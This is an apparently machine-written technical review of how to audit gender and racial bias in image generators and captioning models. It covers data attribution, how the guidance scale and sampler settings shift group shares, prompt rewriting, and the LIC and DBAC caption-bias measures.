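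### Checking attributions against retraining

Researchers compare these methods with the linear datamodelling score. They draw many random subsets of the training data, each often containing half the images, and retrain the model on every subset. They then use the attributions to predict the result for each retrained model. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results. A score of 1 means the method put the retrained models in the right order, and 0 means its order was no better than chance. Because the score measures only order, a method can score well and still be wrong about the size of every effect.

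In all of Mlodozeniec and colleagues' tests, which used sets of small images, K-FAC influence functions scored higher than TRAK. Removing the images that the influence functions ranked highest also changed the retrained models more than removing the top-ranked images from other methods. But the influence functions' predictions often had the wrong sign. They predicted that removing some groups of images would make a given picture fit the model better, but retraining without those groups mostly made it fit worse.

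The noise added in diffusion training causes another error. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, studied TracIn, a method that needs no Hessian. At saved stages of training, it compares the gradients for each training image and a generated image. An image's gradient shows how changing the model's weights would affect its error on that image. Training images whose gradients point the same way as the generated image's count as helpful, and larger gradients count for more. In a diffusion model, the gradient's size depends heavily on how much noise was added to the image, which is set by a randomly chosen timestep. An image that happened to get a timestep with large gradients can therefore look influential for almost any output.

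To test how much this matters, the researchers took 500 images from a training set of 10,000 paintings that TracIn had rated as having almost no influence on a given picture. They recalculated the scores using the timestep at which each image's slope was longest. The images moved an average of 4,287 places in the ranking, though only the timesteps had changed. The corrected method, Diffusion-ReTrac, rescales the slopes so that their length no longer dominates. Without such a correction, a list of the ten training images that most influenced a model to depict a CEO as a man may mostly reflect which images happened to get certain timesteps.

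### Why a group's share is harder to attribute

Data attribution usually explains one picture at a time by estimating how a training image affects the model's error on that picture. This error covers the whole picture, so the training images ranked highest for a picture of a male CEO may match his desk, his pose or the lighting and have little to do with his gender. Averaging the rankings over thousands of pictures doesn't solve this, because the method still estimates effects on the error and not on the share of generated CEOs who are women.

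The formula is difficult to apply directly to the share because it requires a quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters. An auditor measures the share by generating pictures, labelling each one as a man or a woman, and counting the labels. A tiny change in the parameters usually leaves every label the same. The auditor could use the classifier's estimated probability of "woman" instead of the label, but would then have to calculate slopes through every sampling step, and the classifier's errors would carry over into the attribution.

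Single images also have tiny effects. In the one-parameter model, if 3,000 of the 10,000 training images show women, removing one image of a woman lowers the share of women by 0.007 percentage points and removing ten lowers it by 0.07 points, but removing 1,000 lowers it from 30% to about 22%. Even if ten images each had twenty times the usual effect, perhaps because the dataset contained many copies of them, together they would move the share by only 1.4 points, so a list of the ten most influential images would miss nearly all of the cause.

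Nobody seems to have measured this for a group's share in a large generator, but one result from Mlodozeniec and colleagues is consistent with it. With enough training data, a model's probability of producing a given picture hardly changed, whichever random half they removed. Removing a random half leaves out about five of any ten images, so if ten images had been decisive, the retrained models should have differed. The result doesn't show that the data is unimportant, because a random half contains almost the same mix of people as the whole.

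For the same reason, the usual check works poorly for shares. The share of women in random halves of those 10,000 images would typically differ from the share in the full set by only half a percentage point. An auditor would have to generate about 32,000 pictures with each retrained model to measure its output that precisely, and chance differences between training runs could still hide the effect. A better approach would be to make the subsets differ on purpose, for example by removing up to half of the images of women.

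### Attributing the diversity of a face generator

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, came closest to attributing a group's share. They trained a face generator on photographs of 50 celebrities and estimated how much each celebrity's images contributed to the demographic diversity of the output. To measure diversity, software sorted generated faces into 20 clusters of similar images. If $p_k$ is the share of faces in cluster $k$, the diversity is the entropy

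$$-\sum_{k=1}^{20} p_k \log p_k,$$

which is highest when all the clusters are equally common.

The researchers calculated a Shapley value, a concept from game theory, for each celebrity. This is the average change in diversity when that person's images are added to a combination of the others' images, across all possible combinations. With 50 people there are about a quadrillion combinations, so the researchers sampled some of them. They removed about three quarters of the model's parameters and briefly fine-tuned the smaller model on each sampled combination. This took 23 minutes each time, about a tenth of the time needed to retrain from scratch.

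The linear datamodelling scores below compare the face generator with a second model trained on 20 classes of objects, for which the researchers attributed a standard image quality score:

| Method | Diversity of faces | Quality of object images |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 26% | 61% |
| Most similar pixels | 22% | −32% |
| TRAK, summed over images | 3% | 8% |
| Removing one contributor at a time | −1% | 31% |
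| D-TRAK, summed over images | −27% | 11% |

For diversity, adding up the effects of individual images with TRAK worked barely better than chance, and with D-TRAK it tended to put the models in the wrong order. Even the Shapley values scored only 26%, little better than comparing pixels. The setting was fairly easy, since removing one of 50 celebrities changes the data far more than removing one image from millions. Still, when Lin and colleagues removed the 40% of celebrities with the highest Shapley values and retrained the model, diversity fell by 7.8%, and the most valuable celebrities tended to come from less common clusters.

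Entropy is also a poor substitute for the share of women, because a generator that draws 80% men has the same entropy over two groups as one that draws 80% women. An auditor who wanted more women could therefore remove the wrong images. The clusters may also partly reflect hair or pose. Attributing the share of women instead of entropy would avoid both problems, but it would still require retraining many models.

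### Recent work and a more practical approach

Studies that trace a demographic skew to particular training examples appear to be rare, even in 2025 and 2026. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) continues the work on crediting contributors, using a method that avoids retraining, and repeats the warning that attributions based on training error can be a poor guide to properties such as diversity.

Other researchers look for the bias inside the network. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) trains a sparse autoencoder, which represents a network's internal activity as a small number of active features, and scores how much each feature contributes to biased output. This can show where in the network a stereotype takes effect and let a developer suppress it. It doesn't show whether the stereotype came from news photographs, stock images or the text encoder, because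 the method analyses the trained generator's images, not its training data.

For now, an auditor with access to the data would probably learn more from testing a few large groups of images than from ranking individual images. To study how a model depicts engineers, the groups could be stock photographs, company websites, news pictures and images whose captions state a gender. The auditor could remove or reweight one group at a time and retrain a smaller model several times for each change. If removing stock photographs raised the share of women among the generated engineers by six percentage points in every run, that would be good evidence that those photographs contribute to the bias, at least in the smaller model, even if no single photograph had a measurable effect.

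## Keeping sampling settings from being mistaken for training effects

The share of women in a generator's images depends on its trained weights, but also on the guidance scale, the number of denoising steps, the sampler (the procedure that carries out those steps) and any text that software adds to the prompt. Developers may recommend new settings for a fine-tuned model. *VISTA* (2026), an audit of vision-language models, used images from SDXL-Turbo, a fast model derived from SDXL, run at its default of 4 steps and a guidance scale of 0. SDXL normally uses dozens of steps and a much higher guidance scale, so comparing the two models at their defaults can't separate the effect of the extra training from that of the settings.

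### How guidance changes a group's share

At every step, a guided diffusion model predicts the noise twice, once with the user's prompt $y$ and once with a null prompt $\varnothing$, usually an empty text. Unlike a neutral prompt, a null prompt requests nothing at all. The sampler combines the two predictions:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t,\varnothing) + w\,[\epsilon(x_t,y) - \epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)].$$

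Here $w$ is the guidance scale. At $w = 1$ the null predictions cancel, leaving plain conditional sampling. At higher values the sampler amplifies the difference the prompt makes.

Each noise prediction is proportional to the slope of the log-probability of the noisy image. Mixing the predictions with weights $w$ and $1-w$ therefore mixes the log-probabilities in the same way, and the ideal result is

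$$p_w(x \mid y) \propto p(x \mid y)^w\, p(x)^{1-w}.$$

Now suppose that pictures differ only in whether they show a woman or a man. Let $P_y$ be the share of women under the prompt at $w = 1$, and $P_\varnothing$ their share without a prompt. Dividing the expression for women by the one for men removes the unknown constant and gives the odds of a woman under guidance:

$$\frac{P_w}{1-P_w} = \left(\frac{P_y}{1-P_y}\right)^{w}\left(\frac{P_\varnothing}{1-P_\varnothing}\right)^{1-w}.$$

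If women are 30% of the pictures under the prompt and 45% without it, the odds are 0.429 and 0.818. At $w = 3$, the guided odds are $0.429^3 \times 0.818^{-2} \approx 0.118$, a share of about 10.5%. The result depends heavily on the share without a prompt:

| Women without a prompt | $w = 1$ | $w = 2$ | $w = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 42% | 56% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 45% | 30% | 18% | 10.5% |
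| 55% | 30% | 13% | 5% |

Guidance moves the share of women in generated images away from the share the model produces without a prompt, which isn't necessarily 50%. If that share is low, guidance can raise women from a minority to a majority of the images generated for a prompt.

The table also shows two ways to misread a test of fine-tuning. An auditor who ran the original model at $w = 2$ and the fine-tuned one at $w = 3$ could see the share of women fall from 18% to 10.5% even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. Fine-tuning might also leave the share with the prompt at 30% when $w = 1$ but raise the share without a prompt from 45% to 55%. The share of women at $w = 3$ would then fall from 10.5% to 5% because of training, and an auditor who tested only at $w = 1$ would miss it. Auditors therefore need to test both versions at $w = 1$ and at the scale people use.

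Real samplers only approximate the formula. The prompt fits some pictures in a group better than others, so the group doesn't behave like a single outcome. The formula also sets a separate target at every noise level, and a sampler that follows these targets in turn generally doesn't reach the last one. The network's predictions also contain errors, and the sampler takes a limited number of steps.

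### Evidence from models with a known skew

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, tested the effect on red and green digits. In the training data, the share of red ranged from 20% for one digit to 80% for another. At a guidance scale of $w = 1$, the generated shares were about two percentage points from the training shares, and the gap widened as the scale rose. About two thirds of that change occurred between the two lowest scales tested. Studies of text-to-image models often leave out such low scales because the pictures look poor, so they may miss most of the effect.

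The researchers then used classifier guidance, which needs no null prompt, to guide one diffusion model with two classifiers. One classifier was trained on the original digits and the other on digits with the colour shares reversed. With the two classifiers, the colour shares moved in opposite directions. Since the diffusion model's weights were the same both times, guidance must have caused the difference.

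*How I Met Your Bias* reports similar results for its models of digits and faces. Its guidance scale starts at 0 for plain conditional sampling, so a value of 3 equals 4 in the formula above. The associations built into the training data were weaker in the generated images than in the data when guidance was low and steps were few, and stronger when guidance was high.

One failed experiment in the paper shows how the effect of a sampling setting could be mistaken for an effect of training. Each of ten digits had its own usual background colour, and the nine's was grey. At high guidance, grey backgrounds disappeared from the generated nines, although most nines in the training data had them. Grey was close to the average of all the colours, and guidance pushes pictures away from the average. The researchers switched to two digits with red and green backgrounds, which avoids this problem.

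### Steps and added noise

Some samplers are deterministic, so the starting noise fixes the picture. Others add a little fresh noise during sampling. *How I Met Your Bias* reports that adding more fresh noise strengthened the association between digit and colour, although the researchers had expected it to produce rarer kinds of picture. They suggest that most paths from noise to picture lead to the common kind, so a random jump is more likely to land on one of those paths.

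The timing of the noise mattered too. Noise made almost no difference when it was added at the very start, before the background colour had formed, or at the end, when only details remained. If gender forms similarly in pictures of people, two samplers that add the same total noise at different times could still produce different gender proportions.

The number of sampling steps can also have a large effect. In one digit model, changing only this number varied the share of pictures with the expected colour from 46% to 74%, with little visible change in quality. The researchers think that a few large steps cause numerical errors early on, and that later steps correct these errors but sometimes produce a rarer kind of picture.

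They also prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 with "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of steps from 6 to 250. Men's share generally rose with more steps, ranging from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women went from about one lawyer in 20 to one in 77. Each setting had at least 673 usable pictures, enough to rule out chance as the main explanation. Labelling errors may account for part of the rise. Pictures made in few steps are crude and harder to label, and errors would move such a lopsided share towards 50%. But a quality score levelled off early while men's share kept rising, so poor pictures are unlikely to explain all of the rise.

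This result doesn't quite match the digit experiments. There, the number of steps mattered only when the sampler added noise, but the sampler used for the lawyers was deterministic. The paper also doesn't report how many of the lawyers in LAION's images are women, so it shows that the skew changed with the settings, but not that any setting amplified a skew in the training data.

The researchers argue that sampling with a very large number of steps comes closest to the distribution the model learned. An auditor comparing a model's output with its training data should therefore use many steps and conditional sampling without guidance, if the pictures are good enough to label. The usual settings are better for measuring what people see. Guidance at those settings may explain part of the amplification in Stable Diffusion 1.4 that remained after correcting for captions.

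### Why guidance can affect women and men unequally

Kim and colleagues next measured the effect in three text-to-image models, generating 300 pictures per occupation and prompt at each of five guidance scales. For 25 occupations with US workforce figures and four prompts each, they checked whether the real workforce's majority gender made up a larger share of the pictures at the highest scale than at the lowest.

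| | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority grew, in occupations with mostly men | 75.0% | 96.2% |
| Majority grew, in occupations with mostly women | 70.8% | 39.6% |
| Average growth where it grew, mostly men | 8.4 points | 18.2 points |
| Average growth where it grew, mostly women | 5.2 points | 13.1 points |
| Share of women at which guidance had no effect | 61% | 63% |
| The same share after the correction | 52% | 50% |

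The first two figures for Stable Diffusion 3 correspond to 39 of 52 cases and 34 of 48, a difference that chance could easily produce. For FLUX.2 they correspond to 50 of 52 and 19 of 48, a difference that is much harder to explain by chance.

The formula may explain this. Guidance has no effect when the share under the prompt equals the share without one, so the figures of 61% and 63% suggest that both models lean towards women when they have no prompt. If the share without a prompt were 63%, the formula gives a fall from 55% women in an occupation at $w = 1$ to about 31% at $w = 4$, FLUX.2's default. Stronger guidance could therefore make a model that favours women in general draw fewer of them in a particular job.

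These figures are only rough estimates of the share without a prompt. In the test with coloured digits, guidance had no effect at 45%, although red made up 50% of the training data. Kim and colleagues speculate that the lean towards women arose when developers rebalanced their data, but neither developer has published its data. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the no-effect point was below 50%, possibly because LAION's images show more men.

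To test the explanation, they shifted the null prompt's vector towards "male". Let $E$ be the text encoder. The new null prompt for request $y$ is

$$E(\varnothing_y) = E(\varnothing) + \alpha(y)\,\frac{E(\text{male})-E(\text{female})}{\lVert E(\text{male})-E(\text{female})\rVert},$$

with a negative $\alpha$ for a shift towards "female". The point of no effect moved close to 50%, and the difference in how strongly guidance amplified the skew on the two sides of that point shrank from 3.8 points to 0.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 and from 8.2 to 4.7 in FLUX.2. This is better evidence than the correlation alone because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the imbalance changed with it.

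The same shift can make a model's output more stable across scales. For each prompt, the researchers searched for the $\alpha$ that kept the share of women most nearly constant. In FLUX.2, this cut the average gap between the highest and lowest share from 15.9 points to 8.4. The shares were still very unequal, however, as the corrected occupations were on average 36 points from an even split at their worst scale, compared with 44 before.

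Changing the guidance scale can also undo a correction made by training. Kim and colleagues tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had fine-tuned for balance at a guidance scale of 7.5. Across scales from 2.5 to 12.5, the share of women in its images varied by 19.3 points on average. Fine-tuning with randomly chosen scales reduced the variation to 12.0 points but raised the average distance from an even split from 14.1 to 16.5 points. Shifting the null prompt reduced the variation to 9.4 points and left the average distance nearly unchanged.

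The direction of guidance's effect is harder to predict for race. In Stable Diffusion 3, higher guidance increased the largest racial group's share for some occupations and reduced it for others, and the mix of four racial groups shifted by about 20 points on average. This complicates comparisons between model versions. Gupta and Brown report that the white share rose from 56.7% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 62.0% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Newer training data could explain the rise, but so could a difference in how guidance affects the two models.

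### Gender differences inside Stable Diffusion

Guidance exaggerates a difference that must already exist in the model. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, looked for the stage at which this difference appears. They wrote prompts in sets of three, such as "A person playing an instrument" and the same sentence with "man" or "woman" in place of "person", and used the same starting noise for all three. They compared the prompts' vectors, the denoised representations just before decoding, and the finished pictures.

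At all three stages, the neutral version was closer to the masculine one. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the text vectors for neutral and masculine prompts had a similarity of 0.931, compared with 0.909 for neutral and feminine prompts. After denoising, the similarities were 0.798 and 0.770. Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias originates in the text encoder.

The other versions make it less certain that the encoder is the cause. Stable Diffusion 2.0 has a different encoder, and the gap between its text vectors was only 0.002, but the gap after denoising was 0.023, nearly as large as in version 1.4. Similarities at different stages aren't on a common scale, so the tiny gap could still matter, but the denoising network may also add to the difference. Showing that the encoder is the cause would require changing its vectors and keeping everything else fixed.

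The study also found that objects the prompt didn't mention, such as clothes and backgrounds, varied with the gender word, while objects named in the prompt mostly didn't. Suits and sports appeared more with "man", and children and food more with "woman", differences that an auditor who only counts faces would miss.

### Text that the user doesn't see

A commercial system may rewrite the prompt before the generator receives it. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, a language model adds detail to prompts by default for several versions of Imagen 3 and 4. Developers can turn it off, though this may reduce quality. The service returns the rewritten text only if the original prompt has fewer than 30 words, so an auditor can't inspect the rewrites of longer prompts.

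*Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) analyzes the prompts that a language model rewrote for DALL·E 3. The rewritten prompts averaged nearly four sentences and often specified gender, race, ethnicity or age. The word "traditional" appeared in 88% of the prompts about cooking. A stereotype in those pictures could therefore come from the language model, even if the generator drew exactly what the text described.

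OpenAI describes the safety checks for ChatGPT Images 2.5 at some length but does not mention prompt rewriting. Outside audits such as Balestri's treat commercial systems as black boxes. He found that the prompts "a human being" and "someone" produced very different shares of women in the same system, which could reflect the generator, a rewriter or both.

Prompt rewriting can also widen the margin of error. Suppose a system rewrites a neutral prompt ten times, each version names a gender, and the auditor makes ten pictures from each version. The 100 pictures contain only ten independent choices of gender, so the margin is about 30 percentage points rather than 10.

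A language model can influence a picture without rewriting the prompt. Qwen-Image, for example, uses one as its text encoder, together with a system prompt, a fixed instruction on how to interpret the request. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) compared eight generators on 1,024 prompts, with ten pictures per prompt. They scored how far the pictures were from an even mix of gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, from 0 to 1. Generators with language models scored higher on average, but they also differ from the others in training data and architecture. The ranking also depends partly on the labelling software. When GPT-4o labelled the pictures, FLUX.1-Kontext, which has no language model, scored higher than SANA 1.5, which has one.

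Changing only the instructions is a better test. On plain occupation prompts, the scores were:

| Instructions | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Default system prompt, user's prompt rewritten | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| New system prompt for each request | 0.804 | 0.746 |

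Removing the default system prompt lowered the scores by only 0.010 to 0.014, so the prompt explains little of the skew in these two models. The paper describes the prompt's influence as strong, mainly because removing it weakened gender associations in the text vectors. When the researchers had the language model turn its internal representation back into text, that text matched the people in the pictures 64% of the time, but this figure is hard to interpret without the rate expected by chance.

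A general fairness instruction made both models slightly worse. The best method, FairPro, has the language model identify likely stereotypes in each request and write a suitable system prompt. It worked better in SANA, but the pictures matched the prompts slightly less closely. The scores come from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Rewriting the user's prompt barely helped in this test, but it had a large effect in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025). There, the share of people of colour in pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 rose from 25% to about 55% with three of the four language models tested. The wording of the rewrites may explain the difference. Park and colleagues' rewriter turned "A doctor" into "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which doesn't describe the person's appearance. In the other study,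 the better rewriters, ChatGPT and Claude, specified visible features of the person. That study used only 14 job prompts with four pictures each, so its exact percentages are uncertain.

### Settings to record

An auditor comparing a model before and after fine-tuning should keep these settings the same where possible, and record them for both versions:

- **Model and text encoder:** the exact version of each, or the date of the test for a commercial system.
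- **Prompt:** the full wording, including the null prompt. Many interfaces let users replace the null prompt with a "negative prompt" listing unwanted features, which changes what guidance pushes away from.
- **Guidance:** the scale, and whether 0 or 1 means plain conditional sampling. Some models, such as FLUX.1-dev, have learned to imitate guided output and, as *Strike a POSE* (2026) notes, make no separate prediction without the prompt. The same number can mean something different for them.
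- **Sampler:** its name, the number of steps, and the amount and timing of any added noise.
- **Resolution:** the width and height of the pictures.
- **Seeds:** the numbers that determine the starting noise. Using the same seeds for both versions lets an auditor count how many individual pictures changed from a woman to a man. *Strike a POSE* uses separate seeds for choosing settings and for reporting results, which avoids picking the settings that happened to suit the test pictures.
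- **Hidden text:** the system prompt, whether a rewriter was on, and every rewritten prompt the system returns.
- **Blocked requests:** how many pictures the system refused to make for each prompt, since refusals can remove some groups more often than others.

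## Measuring amplification in image captions

Bias amplification is easier to test in captioning models than in image generators. An auditor can have the model describe a photograph that people have already described, then compare the descriptions. Both describe the same person, so the comparison avoids the mismatch between short prompts and web captions that distorted early results for Stable Diffusion.

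Most of this research uses the human-written captions in MS-COCO (COCO). Researchers train or fine-tune a model on one part of the collection and test it on another. The human captions for the test photographs serve as the baseline because they come from the same project as the training captions.

### What can be biased in a caption

A captioning model can mention one gender too often. COCO has about 2.25 photographs of men for every photograph of a woman, so a model that mentions men three times as often as women increases the skew. A model can also make more errors for one group. If it calls 2% of men women and 10% of women men, its overall error rate on COCO is only about 4.5%, even though the error rates for men and women differ by eight percentage points.

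A caption can get the gender word right and still be biased in the rest of its wording, which counting gender words doesn't detect. A model might say a woman is wearing a dress when she is wearing jeans, or mention the man's laptop in one office photograph and the woman's smile in a similar one.

Checking for errors requires gender labels that don't come from the captions. Earlier researchers had often inferred a person's gender from the captions annotators wrote, so an annotator's guess counted as the right answer. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, had crowd workers label the people in the photographs instead. Of 5,413 images that already had a caption-based label, the workers could not assign a single gender to 32.3%, for example because the person was too small or the picture showed both men and women.

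### How LIC works

Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, used these labels to measure bias in the rest of the sentence. Their measure, LIC (Leakage for Image Captioning), starts from the idea that if captions described women and men alike, nobody could guess a person's gender once the gender words were hidden. It takes six steps:

1. Collect human and model captions for the same photographs, half of them of women and half of men.
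2. Replace every gender word, such as "woman" or "he", with the same placeholder.
3. In the human captions, also replace any word that the model never uses. People have a larger vocabulary, and their rarer words can reveal gender, which would make the model look less biased by comparison.
4. Train one classifier to guess gender from the human captions and another to guess it from the model's captions.
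5. Test each classifier on captions it has not seen. A correct guess scores the classifier's confidence in it, and a wrong guess scores zero.
6. Average the scores for each set and subtract the human average from the model's.

If $s_i$ is the confidence of guess $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, the average for $n$ model captions is

$$\text{LIC}_M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i c_i.$$

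$\text{LIC}_D$ is the same average computed over the human captions, and $\text{LIC} = \text{LIC}_M - \text{LIC}_D$. A classifier with no useful information is right half the time with a confidence of 0.5, so unbiased captions score 0.25 on either average rather than zero.

In this invented example, "someone" replaces the gender words:

| Person | Human caption | Score | Model caption | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
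| Woman | Someone waiting with an umbrella | 0.7 | Someone in a dress with an umbrella | 0.9 |
| Woman | Someone riding a wave | 0 | Someone riding a wave | 0 |
| Man | Someone throwing a ball | 0.8 | Someone playing baseball | 0.9 |
| Man | Someone cutting a cake | 0 | Someone in a tie cutting a cake | 0.6 |
| **Average** | | **0.375** | | **0.60** |

LIC is 0.60 − 0.375 = 0.225, or 22.5 on the scale from 0 to 100 researchers normally use. The word "tie" turned a wrong guess into a correct one, and would have done so even if the man wasn't wearing a tie, because the classifier uses only the caption, not the photograph. Accurate and invented details therefore have the same effect on LIC.

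### Why correcting the gender word made captions more stereotyped

Hirota and colleagues tested nine captioning models, and all of them had a positive LIC in the main experiment. The lowest score was 3.7, for an early model called NIC. The highest was 11.8, for a version of NIC with Equalizer, a method that other researchers had designed in 2018 to reduce gender bias. Equalizer adds a penalty during training so that the model bases gender words on the person in the picture and not on the surroundings. The fairest comparison is with NIC+, a version that had the same extra training data but no Equalizer:

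| | NIC+ | NIC+ with Equalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Captions with the wrong gender | 12.9% | 7.7% |
| Captions about men for each caption about a woman | 2.89 | 1.91 |
| Average score of the model's captions | 46.7 | 51.3 |
| Average score of the human captions | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| **LIC** | **7.2** | **11.8** |

Equalizer did what its designers intended, but it also made gender easier to predict from the rest of the caption. Hirota and colleagues suggest that a model trained to get the gender right also produces words associated with that gender, even when the picture doesn't show what they describe. The result held when they tried two other text encoders in the classifier, with Equalizer raising LIC by 5.5 and 3.2 points.

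Part of the increase may come from the lower error rate. The classifier has to guess the gender of the person in the photograph, not the gender word in the caption. If a model mistakes a man for a woman and then adds a handbag to the caption, the handbag misleads the classifier and lowers LIC. If the classifier's guess agreed with the model's gender word 75% of the time, reducing wrong gender words from 12.9% to 7.7% would raise the classifier's accuracy from 68.6% to 71.2%, even if the model used no more stereotypes than before. But a newer model, OSCAR, chose the wrong gender in only 1.4% of its captions and its LIC was 9.2, so a low error rate alone probably doesn't explain a score of 11.8.

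The researchers also looked for the source of the bias by hiding parts of the photographs. Hiding the person and the object most closely linked to gender lowered the score of OSCAR's captions from 48.5 to 39.0, still far above 25. They conclude that the language part of the model produces much of the bias. This doesn't follow, because captions can only reveal a hidden person's gender through clues left in the picture, such as the background, other objects or the outline of the masked area. The language part may exaggerate these clues, but 39.0 is no higher than the score of human captions for the full photographs.

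### Does gender change the object, or the object change the gender?

LIC gives the same kind of score for two errors that need different fixes. A model that writes "a woman holding a knife" too often may mention knives too readily when a picture shows a woman, in which case developers should add training photographs of women with other objects. Or it may write "woman" too readily when a picture shows a knife, in which case they should add photographs of men with knives.

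Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, proposed DBAC (Directional Bias Amplification in Captioning), which has a separate score for each direction. To measure the effect of gender on objects, they hide the gender words and train classifiers, as for LIC. They then calculate

$$\omega = Q\,\frac{P(t)}{P(a)},$$

where $Q$ is a score for how well the classifier guesses gender, $P(t)$ is how often the captions mention the object and $P(a)$ is the share of photographs that show that gender. With $\omega_M$ for the model's captions and $\omega_H$ for the human ones, the result is

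$$\text{DBAC} = \frac{\omega_M-\omega_H}{\omega_M+\omega_H}.$$

The score lies between −1 and 1, and a positive value means amplification. To measure the effect of objects on gender, the researchers hide the object words and have the classifier predict the object.

Nair and colleagues applied DBAC to 13 captioning models. The scores for the effect of gender on objects were negative for all 13, from −9 to −76 on a scale of 100. For the effect of objects on gender, eight scores were positive, and NIC's was the highest at 27. They conclude that the models had become fairer in choosing objects for a given gender, but that most had become more biased in choosing a gender for a given object.

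They warn that three of the models, LLaVA, BakLLaVA and Florence, were not trained on COCO's captions. A difference between LLaVA's captions and COCO's shows that one set is more biased than the other, but LLaVA can't have amplified a bias in captions it never learned from. The word "amplification" is justified for the other ten models, which include all eight with positive scores. The same warning applies to any current model that an auditor tests on COCO without knowing what it was trained on.

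A model can get a negative score, and so appear much less biased than the annotators, just by mentioning an object less often. If people mention guitars in 10% of their captions and the model in only 5%, and a classifier guesses gender equally well from both sets, DBAC is (5 − 10)/(5 + 10), or −33 on the scale of 100. This may partly explain why Hirota and colleagues found amplification in every model, while Nair and colleagues found the opposite for the effect of gender on objects.

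The two studies agree more closely on Equalizer. Its score for the effect of gender on objects was −9, compared with −44 for plain NIC, so it again made this kind of bias worse. The effect of objects on gender fell only slightly, from 27 to 26. But plain NIC was trained on less data than the Equalizer version, which could account for some of the difference.

Both measures depend on the classifier's text encoder. Nair and colleagues tested them with six encoders trained on COCO captions. With LIC, each of the 13 models had a positive score with at least one encoder and a negative score with another, although many scores were close to zero. DBAC's scores for the effect of objects on gender were more consistent, keeping the same sign across all six encoders. With four encoders pretrained on other text, however, the sign reversed for six of the 13 models. LLaVA looked less biased than COCO's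 annotators with the first group of encoders and more biased with the pretrained ones.

The paper's main results and appendix also disagree about BLIP and a model called Att2In. They give scores of the same size with opposite signs, so it is unclear which of the two models amplifies bias. An auditor who uses either measure should try several encoders of both kinds and distrust any result that changes sign.

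### Evidence on race

Zhao and colleagues had crowd workers label the skin colour and perceived gender of 28,315 people in 15,762 COCO photographs, with three workers per person. After merging six skin types into "lighter" and "darker", the researchers counted 61.0% of the people as lighter-skinned and 8.1% as darker-skinned. The workers were unsure or disagreed about the rest. Darker-skinned women were the main subject of only 226 photographs.

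The researchers estimate that COCO's annotators mentioned race for 0.54% of Black people and 0.03% of white people. Most of the six captioning models tested never used racial terms, but one, Transformer, used racial or cultural terms in its captions for 14 images. The human captions for ten of these images contained no such terms. Transformer described people watching a horse and carriage as "a group of indians".

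To compare the rest of the captions, the researchers had to control for differences between the pictures, because darker-skinned people appeared more often outdoors. They masked the people, matched each photograph of a darker-skinned person with a similar one of a lighter-skinned person, and kept the closest 40% of the pairs, a total of 876 photographs. A classifier that saw only the masked pictures could no longer distinguish the two groups.

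They then trained classifiers to predict which group a caption came from. The score is the chance that a classifier rates a random caption from the darker-skinned group as more likely to belong there than a random caption from the other group, so guessing scores 50%. Given only which common words each caption contained, the classifier scored 61.8% on human captions and 62.8% to 68.0% on the models' captions. Given a numerical summary of each caption's meaning, it scored 68.9% on human captions but at most 56.3% on the models'.

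Whether the models amplified racial bias therefore depends on the measure. They seem to have dropped much of the difference in what annotators said about the two groups and added small differences in wording. For example, in captions for similar scenes, AoANet tended to use "road" when the people shown were darker-skinned and "street" when they were lighter-skinned. Hirota and colleagues found racial amplification in all nine models they tested, with LIC between 4.5 and 8.6, but they did not match the photographs by content.

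Zhao and colleagues saw a sign that broader pretraining may lessen bias. OSCAR, which had first learned from a larger collection of images and text, scored 64.4% on the vocabulary test, while the two other recent models scored 66.0% and 68.0%. The evidence is weak, because the test set had only 176 photographs, OSCAR also differs from the others in design, and an older model without the extra pretraining scored even lower, at 62.8%. Hirota and colleagues' results are also mixed. OSCAR's racial LIC was among the lower ones, but its gender LIC was the highest of any model except the one with Equalizer.

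### Current vision-language models

The models in the 2021 and 2022 studies generated short captions in COCO's style. Today's vision-language models are trained on many datasets and follow instructions, and they rarely use the wrong gender word when the person is clearly visible. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, tested six of these models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, on 2,130 COCO photographs, half of men and half of women. The error rates for men and women differed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

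This result covers only gender words, and the researchers counted a caption without one as correct. A model that wrote "man" for every man and "person" for every woman would have had a perfect score. The same six models did much worse when they had to choose between "his" and "her" for a worker photographed with another person. One model's error rate was 45 points higher for women than for men, and another's was 36 points higher for men.

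Examples in the prompt can also shift the gap. When the researchers showed Phi-3.5-vision eight captioned photographs of men before the test picture, its error rates went from nearly equal to 1.9 points higher for women. With eight photographs of women, the error rate was 2.1 points higher for men. Caption quality scores hardly differed between the two conditions, so a developer couldn't have detected the change from those scores alone. Choosing the examples by their similarity to the test picture didn't help, because the pool contained twice as many men as women.

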